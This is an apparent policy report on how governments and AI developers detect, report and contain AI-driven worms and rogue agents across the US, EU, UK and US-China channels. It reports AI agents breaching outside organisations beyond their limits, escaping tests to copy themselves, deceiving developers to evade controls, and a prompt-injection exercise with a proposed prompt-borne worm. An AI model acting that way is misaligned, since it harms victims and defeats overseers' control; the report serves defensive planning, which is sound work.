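| Earliest Anthropic breach, April | Anthropic | Irregular and the victims, 27 July | 85 to 114 | 88 to 117 |
| New South Wales government, around the end of September | OpenAI | The state government | 2 at most | 2 at most |

Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed an intrusion before the developer did. It is a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring, and the attack on it involved hundreds of agents. Developers found the quieter breaches by searching their own records. The table probably makes developers look better at noticing breaches than they are, because it can't include breaches that neither side has found. These cases also don't show that victims rarely notice AI agents in general, since they come from a few companies that went looking after a scare.

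The evidence that one disclosure led to others is stronger, because the companies say so. Anthropic started its review in response to OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that the Hugging Face attack had partly prompted. Hugging Face's own post may have mattered less than it seems, since OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from its own monitoring and the stolen credentials would probably have led it to Hugging Face anyway. OpenAI's announcement probably mattered more. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have looked for months, and at least two organisations would have remained unaware that someone had been in their systems.

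A company that publicly discloses such an incident suffers the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and their victims. This is a reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure alone. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure.

OpenAI and Anthropic had detailed records of what their agents had done, so they could search for old breaches and tell victims who had noticed nothing. No developer would have such records for a worm that ran an open-weight model on captured machines, so the first warning would have to come from a victim or from someone watching the network. A worm that carried its own model might be easier to detect, though, because it would leave much more to notice than the Medicare agent's one small test file.

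Speed would also matter more with self-spreading malware. Hugging Face and OpenAI were both willing to talk, but they still needed four days from the first public post to establish that they were dealing with the same attack. The slow worm in the earlier worked example, which doubles every two days when nobody is removing it, would have quadrupled in that time. Nobody told Services Australia for 83 days, which is long enough for more than 40 doublings, so the worm would have run out of machines to infect long before the email arrived.

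## What the United States has in place

Suppose a hospital group in Ohio is the first victim to notice an AI-driven worm. It finds that one of its servers is running a language model nobody there installed and is logging in to other machines with stolen passwords. Several federal bodies would take the group's report, but in November 2026 few rules required it to send one quickly. CISA, the agency most likely to receive the report, could order only other federal agencies to act on it.

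| Step | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A federal civilian agency reports an infection | Binding |
| A private company reports an infection to CISA | Voluntary for most companies |
| An AI developer warns organisations that its agent broke into | Voluntary under federal guidance |
| An AI developer reports a serious incident to a state government | Binding in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
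| A company shares traces of the worm with other companies | Voluntary |
| A federal civilian agency patches or disconnects machines on CISA's orders | Binding |
| CISA orders a private company to disconnect a machine | Absent |

### Who has to tell the government

CISA coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and health care. The hospital group could also call the FBI, which would investigate, or the health sector's ISAC, which could alert other hospitals. A small hospital with one overworked IT manager might well call its security supplier first.

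MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) describes the form CISA introduced on 9 November. Some of its questions use the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, so that CISA can find connections between incidents that look unrelated. This suits an AI-driven worm fairly well, because two victims might report the same sequence of steps even if they have no file in common. The reports would be more useful if victims also named the AI model they found.

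Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection", but this holds only if someone reads the first organization's report and warns the second. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, which probably made this harder.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies don't have to report incidents under it until CISA finishes a detailed rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, and companies complained about its cost, its scope and its overlap with other reporting duties. The agency missed its September 2026 target and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk.

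According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule will probably take effect in early 2027. Companies in 16 sectors would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The government hasn't published the final text, so these details could change.

"Substantial" incidents include a serious loss of data, a major disruption or a significant compromise of a third party. If an early victim of a worm found only a strange process on one server, it might reasonably decide it had nothing to report, even though early reports are the most useful.

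The rule would also exempt most small businesses. In the earlier worked example, the number of infections kept growing even after organisations with 90% of the machines knew what to look for, because the other 10% kept spreading the worm. Small firms probably own many of that 10%. They could still receive warnings without filing reports, but CISA would know less about what was happening on their networks.

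### Deadlines for AI developers

California and New York have separate laws on how quickly AI developers must report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline.

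Some older rules also apply to particular industries. The table compares the deadlines with the growth of a worm that doubles every two days, which is the rate in the worked example when nobody is removing the worm.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal banking rule | Banks | 36 hours | 1.7-fold |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Larger companies in 16 sectors | 72 hours | 2.8-fold |
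| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large AI developers | 72 hours | 2.8-fold |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 181-fold, or 1.4-fold |
| Federal health privacy rule | Hospitals, after a large leak of patient data | 60 days | No targets left |

These deadlines generally run from when an organisation discovers the incident or decides that it is serious, so the worm would already have been spreading for some time. A further two or three days is still tolerable for a worm this slow. If the worm were as fast as WannaCry, a report that met any of these deadlines could come too late to slow the spread, though it might still help with the clean-up.

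SB 53 might not cover a worm. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that quietly copied itself between office computers might involve none of these.

Both state laws also apply only to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The developer of a small open-weight model like the one in the Toronto worm would fall well below the threshold, and probably wouldn't know that anyone had put its model in a worm.

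### The ten practices for rogue agents

The federal government's advice for AI companies whose agents go outside the limits set for them is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on 16 October. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their models.

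The guidance covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security measures. Actions that an attacker directed don't count, even if the attacker hijacked someone else's agent with a hidden instruction. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

Under this definition, an agent that escaped from a test and began copying itself would be a control incident, but a worm built by a criminal would not. The hospital group in Ohio couldn't tell which had happened, because it would find the same model on the same server either way. Whoever takes its call should therefore tell both the people who handle ordinary cyberattacks and those who handle rogue agents, and let them work out the origin later.

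Several of the practices should make an accidental worm less likely. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to limit agents' access to the internet and to each other, and to build ways to stop them quickly. They single out channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored, because a weight-based replicator has to do both. They also tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes.

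National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the rest of the advice. After an incident, a company should keep the model weights and logs that investigators need, cancel any credentials the agent accessed, and pause similar agents. Before restarting, it should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.

The last three practices concern people outside the company. Companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it used only to reach its final target. Under this practice, OpenAI would have notified the four services whose accounts its agents used during the attack on Hugging Face. Companies should also give victims' responders timelines and transcripts of what the agent did, so that victims would not have to reconstruct the attack from their own logs.

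Under the guidance, companies should first make any reports required by existing law, such as to CISA or the police. They should then voluntarily tell the AI centres at NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, including why the agent acted as it did. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want companies to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

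NIST, NSA and CISA ask each AI company to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and to run drills that include reporting. A channel helps only victims who know which company to contact, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. A shared contact for all the large AI companies would be more useful then.

All of this is voluntary, so a company that knew about a breach for weeks before telling the victim, as OpenAI did with Medicare, would face no penalty under the guidance. National Law Review still expects courts, insurers and customers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable behaviour. That could give companies a strong reason to follow them, but the pressure would take time to build, and a lawsuit years after an outbreak would be too late to help contain the worm.

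In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the practices are written for AI companies and give no instructions to the organisations their agents break into. By his count, four companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour between July and October 2026, the true number is probably above 80, and about half reached an outside party. He says Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

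His company sells services to potential victims, so he has an interest in the argument. His complaint is also a little unfair, because the guidance covers notifying victims at length. But how much a notice helps depends on what the victim does with it. He advises organisations to keep their own logs where agents can't reach them, and to check any account an agent gives of its actions. The hospital group would need such logs no matter who had released the worm.

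NIST has acknowledged some of the remaining gaps. More than 400 people attended its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, and it published the findings on 2 November, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Participants warned that automated attacks may move faster than people can respond. They also said that disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent with access to several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Responders would have to cancel the agent's permissions on all of those services.

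NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A criminal's worm could fall under either part, so there is a risk that neither would cover it.

### Passing the warning on

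Suppose the hospital group does report, and its responders have a good description of the worm's behaviour. Other organisations now need that description.

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to make companies more willing to share information about cyber threats. The act protected companies from lawsuits over threat information they shared in an approved way, and exempted what they gave the government from public-records requests. It did not require anyone to share. Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025, then revived it in November for less than three months. Short renewals are a problem because a cautious company will ask its lawyers whether the protection still applies before it sends anything, which could delay sharing by a day during an outbreak.

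CISA does much of its planning with companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). In January 2025 it published the collaborative's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains what companies can voluntarily report about attacks on AI systems and what CISA may do with the information. The hospital group could follow much of the playbook, even though an AI-driven worm uses AI to attack ordinary computers rather than AI systems.

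In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Its members could help interpret details that a hospital ISAC may not understand, such as which model the worm carries and how much memory it needs. But it would have to work with the existing ISACs, because most victims would belong to one of those or to no ISAC.

AI companies have their own exchange, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model abilities. Sharing would be most useful against an API-based replicator with stolen keys to several companies' models, because one company could warn the others before closing the account. It would be less useful against a worm that runs on local weights, especially if the model's developer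 wasn't a member.

The companies also publish threat reports, like the one in which Google described exploit_agent. These can teach defenders a lot about attackers' methods. But analysts usually write them after the company has finished investigating, so they are more useful for preparing for future worms than for warning about one that is already spreading.

Contracts could also require companies to warn each other of incidents. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger terms on when suppliers must notify customers of an incident, ExecutiveGov reports. Such terms can require a call within hours without a new law or federal rule, but they cover only companies that already do business with each other.

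### Who can order action

CISA can issue emergency directives that require federal civilian agencies to patch, disconnect or inspect their systems. It has no such power over the hospital group or the company that maintains its scanners. It can send them advice, offer help and publish an alert, as it did about ARTEX in November.

A few regulators can do more in their own industries. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, has imposed binding cybersecurity requirements on pipeline companies since the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. But a worm that spread between a hospital, a supplier and a pipeline would move from one regulator's jurisdiction into another's.

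The government can also ask a court for permission to clean machines itself. In December 2023, the FBI used this power to delete Chinese state hackers' malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers, without waiting for each owner to act. This might be the best available tool against malware that spreads slowly among neglected household devices. But investigators must first understand the malware well enough to remove it safely. In the 2023 operation, restarting a router could also undo the protection the FBI had added, leaving the router open to reinfection.

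For a very large attack, there is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, says the government first published it in 2016 and issued a draft update in December 2024, with public comments closing the following February. The draft includes a scale of severity:

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
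| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on security, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have significant consequences |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives |

During a major incident, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate the federal response. According to Matthews, the FBI would lead the investigation, CISA would help affected organisations, and intelligence officials would gather information about the attacker. Forming the group doesn't change any agency's legal powers, so the coordination group couldn't order the hospital group to disconnect anything either.

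The scale rates an incident by its likely consequences, which is right for a worm but hard to do early. A worm on 50 machines looks like level 0 or 1 if officials consider only the damage so far. If the number of infected machines doubles every two days, it could pass a million within a month. To rate the worm properly, officials would need a rough estimate of how fast it is spreading, which they could get only by combining reports from several victims.

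### The exercises with companies

In 2024, CISA led the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through how they would respond to an invented crisis, without touching real systems. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia working through an incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants included OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, several security companies, the FBI and the NSA.

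The exercise addressed the right problem, since it was mainly about who would share what with whom. A second exercise that year tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were starting to use AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. It was sensible to test the playbook while it was still a draft, because people who have to use a plan in an exercise will find steps that don't work.

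Neither exercise was designed to rehearse the spread of a worm. When an incident is confined to a compromised AI product, the maker and its customers can identify each other from contracts and account records. A worm's victims may have no connection to each other before the infection, so responders would first have to find out who they are.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

The research organisation RAND has run an exercise much closer to self-spreading AI malware. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

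In the first half, they learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. By then, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled and whose goals were unknown. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

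In the first half, every group got stuck on who was behind the attack. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. A government would find it very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its cooperation.

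Participants suggested some measures that made sense regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Nearly everything useful the hospital group in Ohio can do is in this category. It should disconnect the server and change its passwords whoever wrote the worm. Attribution matters much more for deciding whether to retaliate than for containing the worm, so uncertainty about the culprit is a poor reason to delay a technical warning.

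Participants also wanted abilities they thought the government lacked. They wanted to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but noted that private companies employ most of the people who could do this. They expected to depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. They wanted to shut down only selected systems, but didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to reach the companies that ran them.

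In the second half, all four groups wanted to counterattack, but nobody was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would destroy electronics. One group realised that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet systems that officials would need to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspicious machines themselves.

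### The case for planning as if for a disaster

Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible once rogue agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. They concluded that the government has to prepare beforehand, with backup systems, secure communications and a detailed plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. In their view, the United States had not yet done the thinking such a plan requires.

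Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion. It considers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results, and argues that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the harm. As with earthquakes, authorities can't know when an incident will happen, but they can assign responsibilities in advance.

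One objection to a special plan for AI is that it may add little. Hospitals need offline backups and a way to work without their computers after any severe cyberattack or long power cut. A separate plan could also give victims another office to notify when they already have several to choose from. If AI-driven worms use familiar weaknesses, as CISA says the ARTEX attacks did, the money might be better spent on fixing those weaknesses.

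Both sides are partly right. The general plan probably covers most of what a hospital would have to do, but it needs additions for the decisions that an AI worm raises and an ordinary attack doesn't. For example, someone has to be ready to obtain a captured model and test it safely, and to ask several AI companies to close a replicator's accounts at the same time. These additions would fit in an appendix, and CISA could rehearse them with the companies that took part in its 2024 exercises.

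### What a tabletop exercise can prove

The RAND exercise is better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what would work. The scenario's designers decided how far the agents had spread, so the conclusion that it might be too late to respond largely reflects that choice. They also had investigators identify the culprit within a week. Participants asked for faster attribution, but the exercise couldn't test whether it is possible or how much damage it would prevent.

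Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, according to RAND's table, and only the fourth run consisted entirely of current or former government officials. The table has no category for companies, although participants repeatedly said that companies would have the information and the expertise. The list of departments that RAND invited doesn't include Homeland Security, which CISA belongs to, so the people who would have taken the hospital's call may not have taken part.

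Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view. They changed the scenario slightly between runs, and they plan more runs in which participants may already have some of the abilities that earlier groups asked for. That would be an improvement, because if a group with quick attribution still argued for most of the two hours, attribution was not the main obstacle.

CISA could use a live drill to measure how long a real warning takes, which a discussion can't do. On a Saturday night, it would give a hospital a harmless file and a description of an imaginary worm, without telling anyone else the date. Observers would record when the hospital reported it, when CISA reached the relevant AI companies and ISACs, and when other hospitals, including small ones, started searching their own machines. The most useful results would be when the warning reached the last hospital and how many hospitals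 it never reached.

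## What Europe has in place, and what links governments

The Ohio hospital group that found a language model on its server would have 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning if it were in Belgium. The European Union (EU) also imposes reporting duties on AI developers and on makers of connected products. But each duty applies only to certain companies in certain circumstances, so a worm could spread for weeks among machines whose owners don't have to report it.

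### Who has to report under EU law

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty to report has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

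The Act says only that these reports must come "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. A signatory must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause is enough to require a report. The company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

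Five days would be much faster than the 29 or more that OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but the Code's deadlines are for telling the regulator, not the victim. The Code is also voluntary, and its criteria for a reportable incident are unclear, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, so a company unsure whether an incident qualifies may be able to delay reporting it. To make companies less afraid to report, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

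NIS2, an EU directive on network security, separately requires operators of important services to report significant incidents. It covers hospitals, energy companies, internet providers and many others, mostly those with at least 50 employees. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. "Significant" includes incidents that *could* cause severe disruption, so an operator that finds a worm on one server probably has to report it even if it hasn't done any damage yet. The planned American rule is weaker on this point. But NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and in May 2025 the Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 member states for failing to complete theirs.

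The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of products that connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn a national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This applies to both new products and those already on sale. Most of the Act's other duties, including security updates, start on 11 December 2027.

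| Law | Who reports | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or running power grids | 2 to 15 days | National market authorities | Postponed |
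| NIS2 | Operators of important services | 24 hours | National CSIRT or regulator | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | 24 hours | National CSIRT and ENISA | In force since September |

An amending law postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, according to National Law Review. The delay matters little for worms, because a criminal won't register a worm's model as a high-risk system.

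### A worm on television boxes

Suppose a worm spreads among Android TV boxes in homes across several EU countries. The boxes are cheap ones like those in Anthropic's experiment. A small factory outside the EU made them, and households ordered them through an online marketplace. The worm carries an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters.

The model's developer would probably have no duty to report. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so training this model on 30 trillion tokens would take

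6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ calculations,

about a sixth of the AI Act's threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models as a systemic risk, but the developer would still have nothing to report until somebody told it about the worm.

| Party | Duty in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Household | None | None |
| Maker of the box | Report the flaw once it knows attackers are using it | 24 hours |
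| Importer or shop | None under the Cyber Resilience Act until December 2027 | None |
| Internet provider | Report if the worm could seriously disrupt its own service | 24 hours |
| Site that hosts the model | None, unless the worm disrupts its own service | None |
| Developer of the model | None | None |
| Hospital that the worm also reaches | Report a significant incident, and any leak of personal data | 24 hours, and 72 hours for the data |

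The maker's duty to report depends on it knowing about the attack, so a factory that never looks for attacks has little reason to start. If it did want to report, it would first have to work out which country's CSIRT to tell. Under the Act, a maker with no main office in the EU reports in the country where its authorised representative is based, or failing that its main importer, then its main distributor, and finally where most of its users live. A large manufacturer can settle this in advance, but a factory selling unbranded boxes may not have a representative, and an EU regulator would struggle to collect a fine from it.

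A CSIRT could email the factory a description of the flaw, which would start its 24-hour reporting deadline. The authorities would already know about the flaw, but the factory would also have to tell the affected users. It probably doesn't have their addresses, but the marketplace does, so an authority would do better to ask the marketplace to contact the buyers.

The internet provider can probably see the spread best. But the boxes belong to its customers, and unless they threaten its network, it can treat them as the customers' problem. It may still report voluntarily. The first party with a clear duty to report might be the hospital, if somebody had plugged one of these boxes into a waiting-room television on a poorly separated network.

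The reporting deadlines are short enough for a worm this slow. If it doubles every three to six days, it grows by only 12–26% in the 24 hours allowed for a first warning, but it grows 32-fold to 1,000-fold in a month when nobody has to report it. Shortening the deadlines would therefore help much less than requiring internet providers to report unusual patterns among their customers' devices. However, providers would have to monitor traffic more closely and would send in many false alarms.

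Some authorities can act against infected devices without waiting for the owners. In December 2024, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security ordered the larger internet providers to redirect traffic from up to 30,000 picture frames, media players and similar devices that carried malware called BadBox. The order worked because the devices contacted central servers for instructions. A worm that carried its own AI model might not contact any server. In that case, providers would have to quarantine infected customers' connections, as some did with Mirai.

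### How the EU would manage the crisis

In June 2025, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted a cyber blueprint that sets out who does what in a large cyberattack. It is a recommendation, so it gives nobody new powers.

If an incident affects more than one country, the state that hears of it first has to tell the other affected states and ENISA. The CSIRTs network, which connects the national response teams, would compare technical traces and agree on how the worm behaves. EU-CyCLONe, a network of the officials who manage cyber crises in each member state, would then assess the consequences and prepare options for governments. ENISA provides staff to support both networks. Ministers and ambassadors would take the political decisions through the Council's crisis arrangements.

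EU law counts an incident as large-scale if it overwhelms one member state or has a significant impact on at least two. A fast worm that shut down hospitals in three countries would qualify within hours. The TV-box worm might not qualify for weeks, since 50,000 slow television boxes do little visible harm. The same problem arises with the American severity scale while a worm is still small. But EU-CyCLONe's job includes preparing for crises, so its members can discuss a small worm that is doubling steadily.

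Neither network can order a company to disconnect a machine, but under NIS2, national regulators can give essential operators binding instructions, with a deadline, to prevent or fix an incident. CISA has no such power over American hospitals. The EU can also send responders from private security companies through a cybersecurity reserve it set up in 2025. They could help the hospital but would be little use for cleaning boxes in people's homes.

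Reports about the same worm may reach different offices. An AI developer would report to the AI Office, and an infected hospital to its national CSIRT. The Commission runs the AI Office and has a seat or observer status in both crisis networks, so it could connect the two reports, but only if its AI and cybersecurity staff talk to each other that day. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single portal for several kinds of cyber incident report. A box on the form for "AI model found on the machine" would help staff match reports about the same worm.

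### The exercise at the AI Action Summit

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran a crisis exercise at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The organisers' briefing, *AI & Cyber* (2025), describes two attacks connected to one fictional AI supplier.

In the first, researchers publish a flaw in the supplier's open-source office assistant, which summarises email and searches documents. Opportunistic attackers use hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential information from several companies, including an invented finance firm. In the second, a state attacker has already broken into the supplier and tampered with the training of a model that watches an airport's security cameras. Showing the cameras a particular image makes the model raise a false alarm, and the airport evacuates. The timetable ran over one afternoon, with stolen data appearing online and the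 airport disruption scheduled for 5 pm.

The scenario would have given players good practice at recognizing that two different incidents have the same source. It is also more demanding than a scenario about an attack on a single product, since the finance firm and the airport would ordinarily have no reason to share information. But neither attack copies itself, and as in CISA's exercises, the supplier could find the victims in its own records.

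The briefing does not name the real participants or report any lessons, so it shows what ANSSI wanted to rehearse but not how well anyone did. A later version could become a worm exercise with one small change, which is to have the tricked assistant also send the hidden instructions to other companies' assistants. The instructions would then be a prompt-borne worm, and the supplier's customer list would no longer include all the victims.

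### The United Kingdom

Britain has left the EU, so these laws do not bind its hospitals. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, takes reports from victims and advises them. The AI Security Institute could probably study a captured model faster than most governments. Neither body is a regulator, and AI companies give the institute early access to their models voluntarily.

Rules from 2018 require operators of essential services to tell their regulator about a serious disruption within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72, and companies would also have to notify affected customers, as Felix explains in *Building a resilient nation*. Fines could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

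The Bill would also cover more companies, including data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt and the larger firms that manage other organisations' computers, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. Regulators could add any supplier whose failure would do serious harm. An attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for the National Health Service, led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A worm that took over a supplier like that could reach many hospitals, so hearing from the supplier first would help.

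Parliament received the Bill in November 2025, and by late September 2026 it had reached report stage in the House of Lords, near the end of its passage (Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). The government tabled changes on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that one of them would help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

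Another change would limit sharing information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The limit is understandable, because incident reports can reveal which hospitals are easy to attack. But it leaves out Japan and South Korea, as well as China, where the maker of a vulnerable device may well be based. Officials would need a way to publish the worm's traces without the victims' details, which should be possible in most cases.

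The Bill would do little about infected TV boxes at home. A product-security law has banned shared default passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024, but boxes people already own can stay in use for years.

### Links between technical teams

Response teams in different countries were working together long before AI worms were a concern. FIRST, which began connecting them in 1990, now has hundreds of members, including China's national team. It also maintains a set of labels for shared information. Red means that only the people in the conversation may have it, amber limits it to those in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it, green allows it to circulate within the security community, and clear means anyone may publish it. The labels let a team send a warning within minutes, without first negotiating a contract.

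This is probably the best existing way to share a worm's traces, though it depends on trust between people who know each other. It works better in some countries than in others, because some have a large team on duty all night and others have only a few people and an email inbox.

National agencies can agree on advice, as CISA and several European agencies did about agentic offensive frameworks. According to Help Net Security, they did so over about a month, which is fast enough for advice on passwords but would be far too slow for a description of a spreading worm.

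The AI institutes have their own international network, which started in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Its members test AI models together and compare methods. If several countries captured copies of a worm, the institutes could divide the work of testing its model and might learn which kinds of machine it attacks most effectively. The network was built for research, so the first call should still go to a CSIRT.

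### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A serious outbreak could easily involve the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries and trust each other very little. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng proposed a system for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it at their Washington summit later that month, along with regular talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

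The channel was still unfinished on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that the two governments were creating it. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. No public account up to the end of November describes anyone using the incident channel, or a procedure for using it.

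Officials have also described the scope of the US-China hotline in different ways. Before the summit, the proposal could have covered warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. In his November speech, Bessent described a channel for each country to report serious incidents involving its own models, as quoted by the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

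The difference matters for a worm that carries an open-weight model. Suppose an unknown criminal releases a worm carrying a Chinese model in Brazil, and American hospitals find it first. Under the narrower description, China should send the warning because the model is Chinese, even though its developer may know nothing about the worm. Under the broader one, whoever finds the worm can send the warning, which is much better for containment.

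Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects that the US-China channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. He told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and assign technical staff to the work. The United States still has work to do on reporting, because its federal guidance on such incidents is voluntary.

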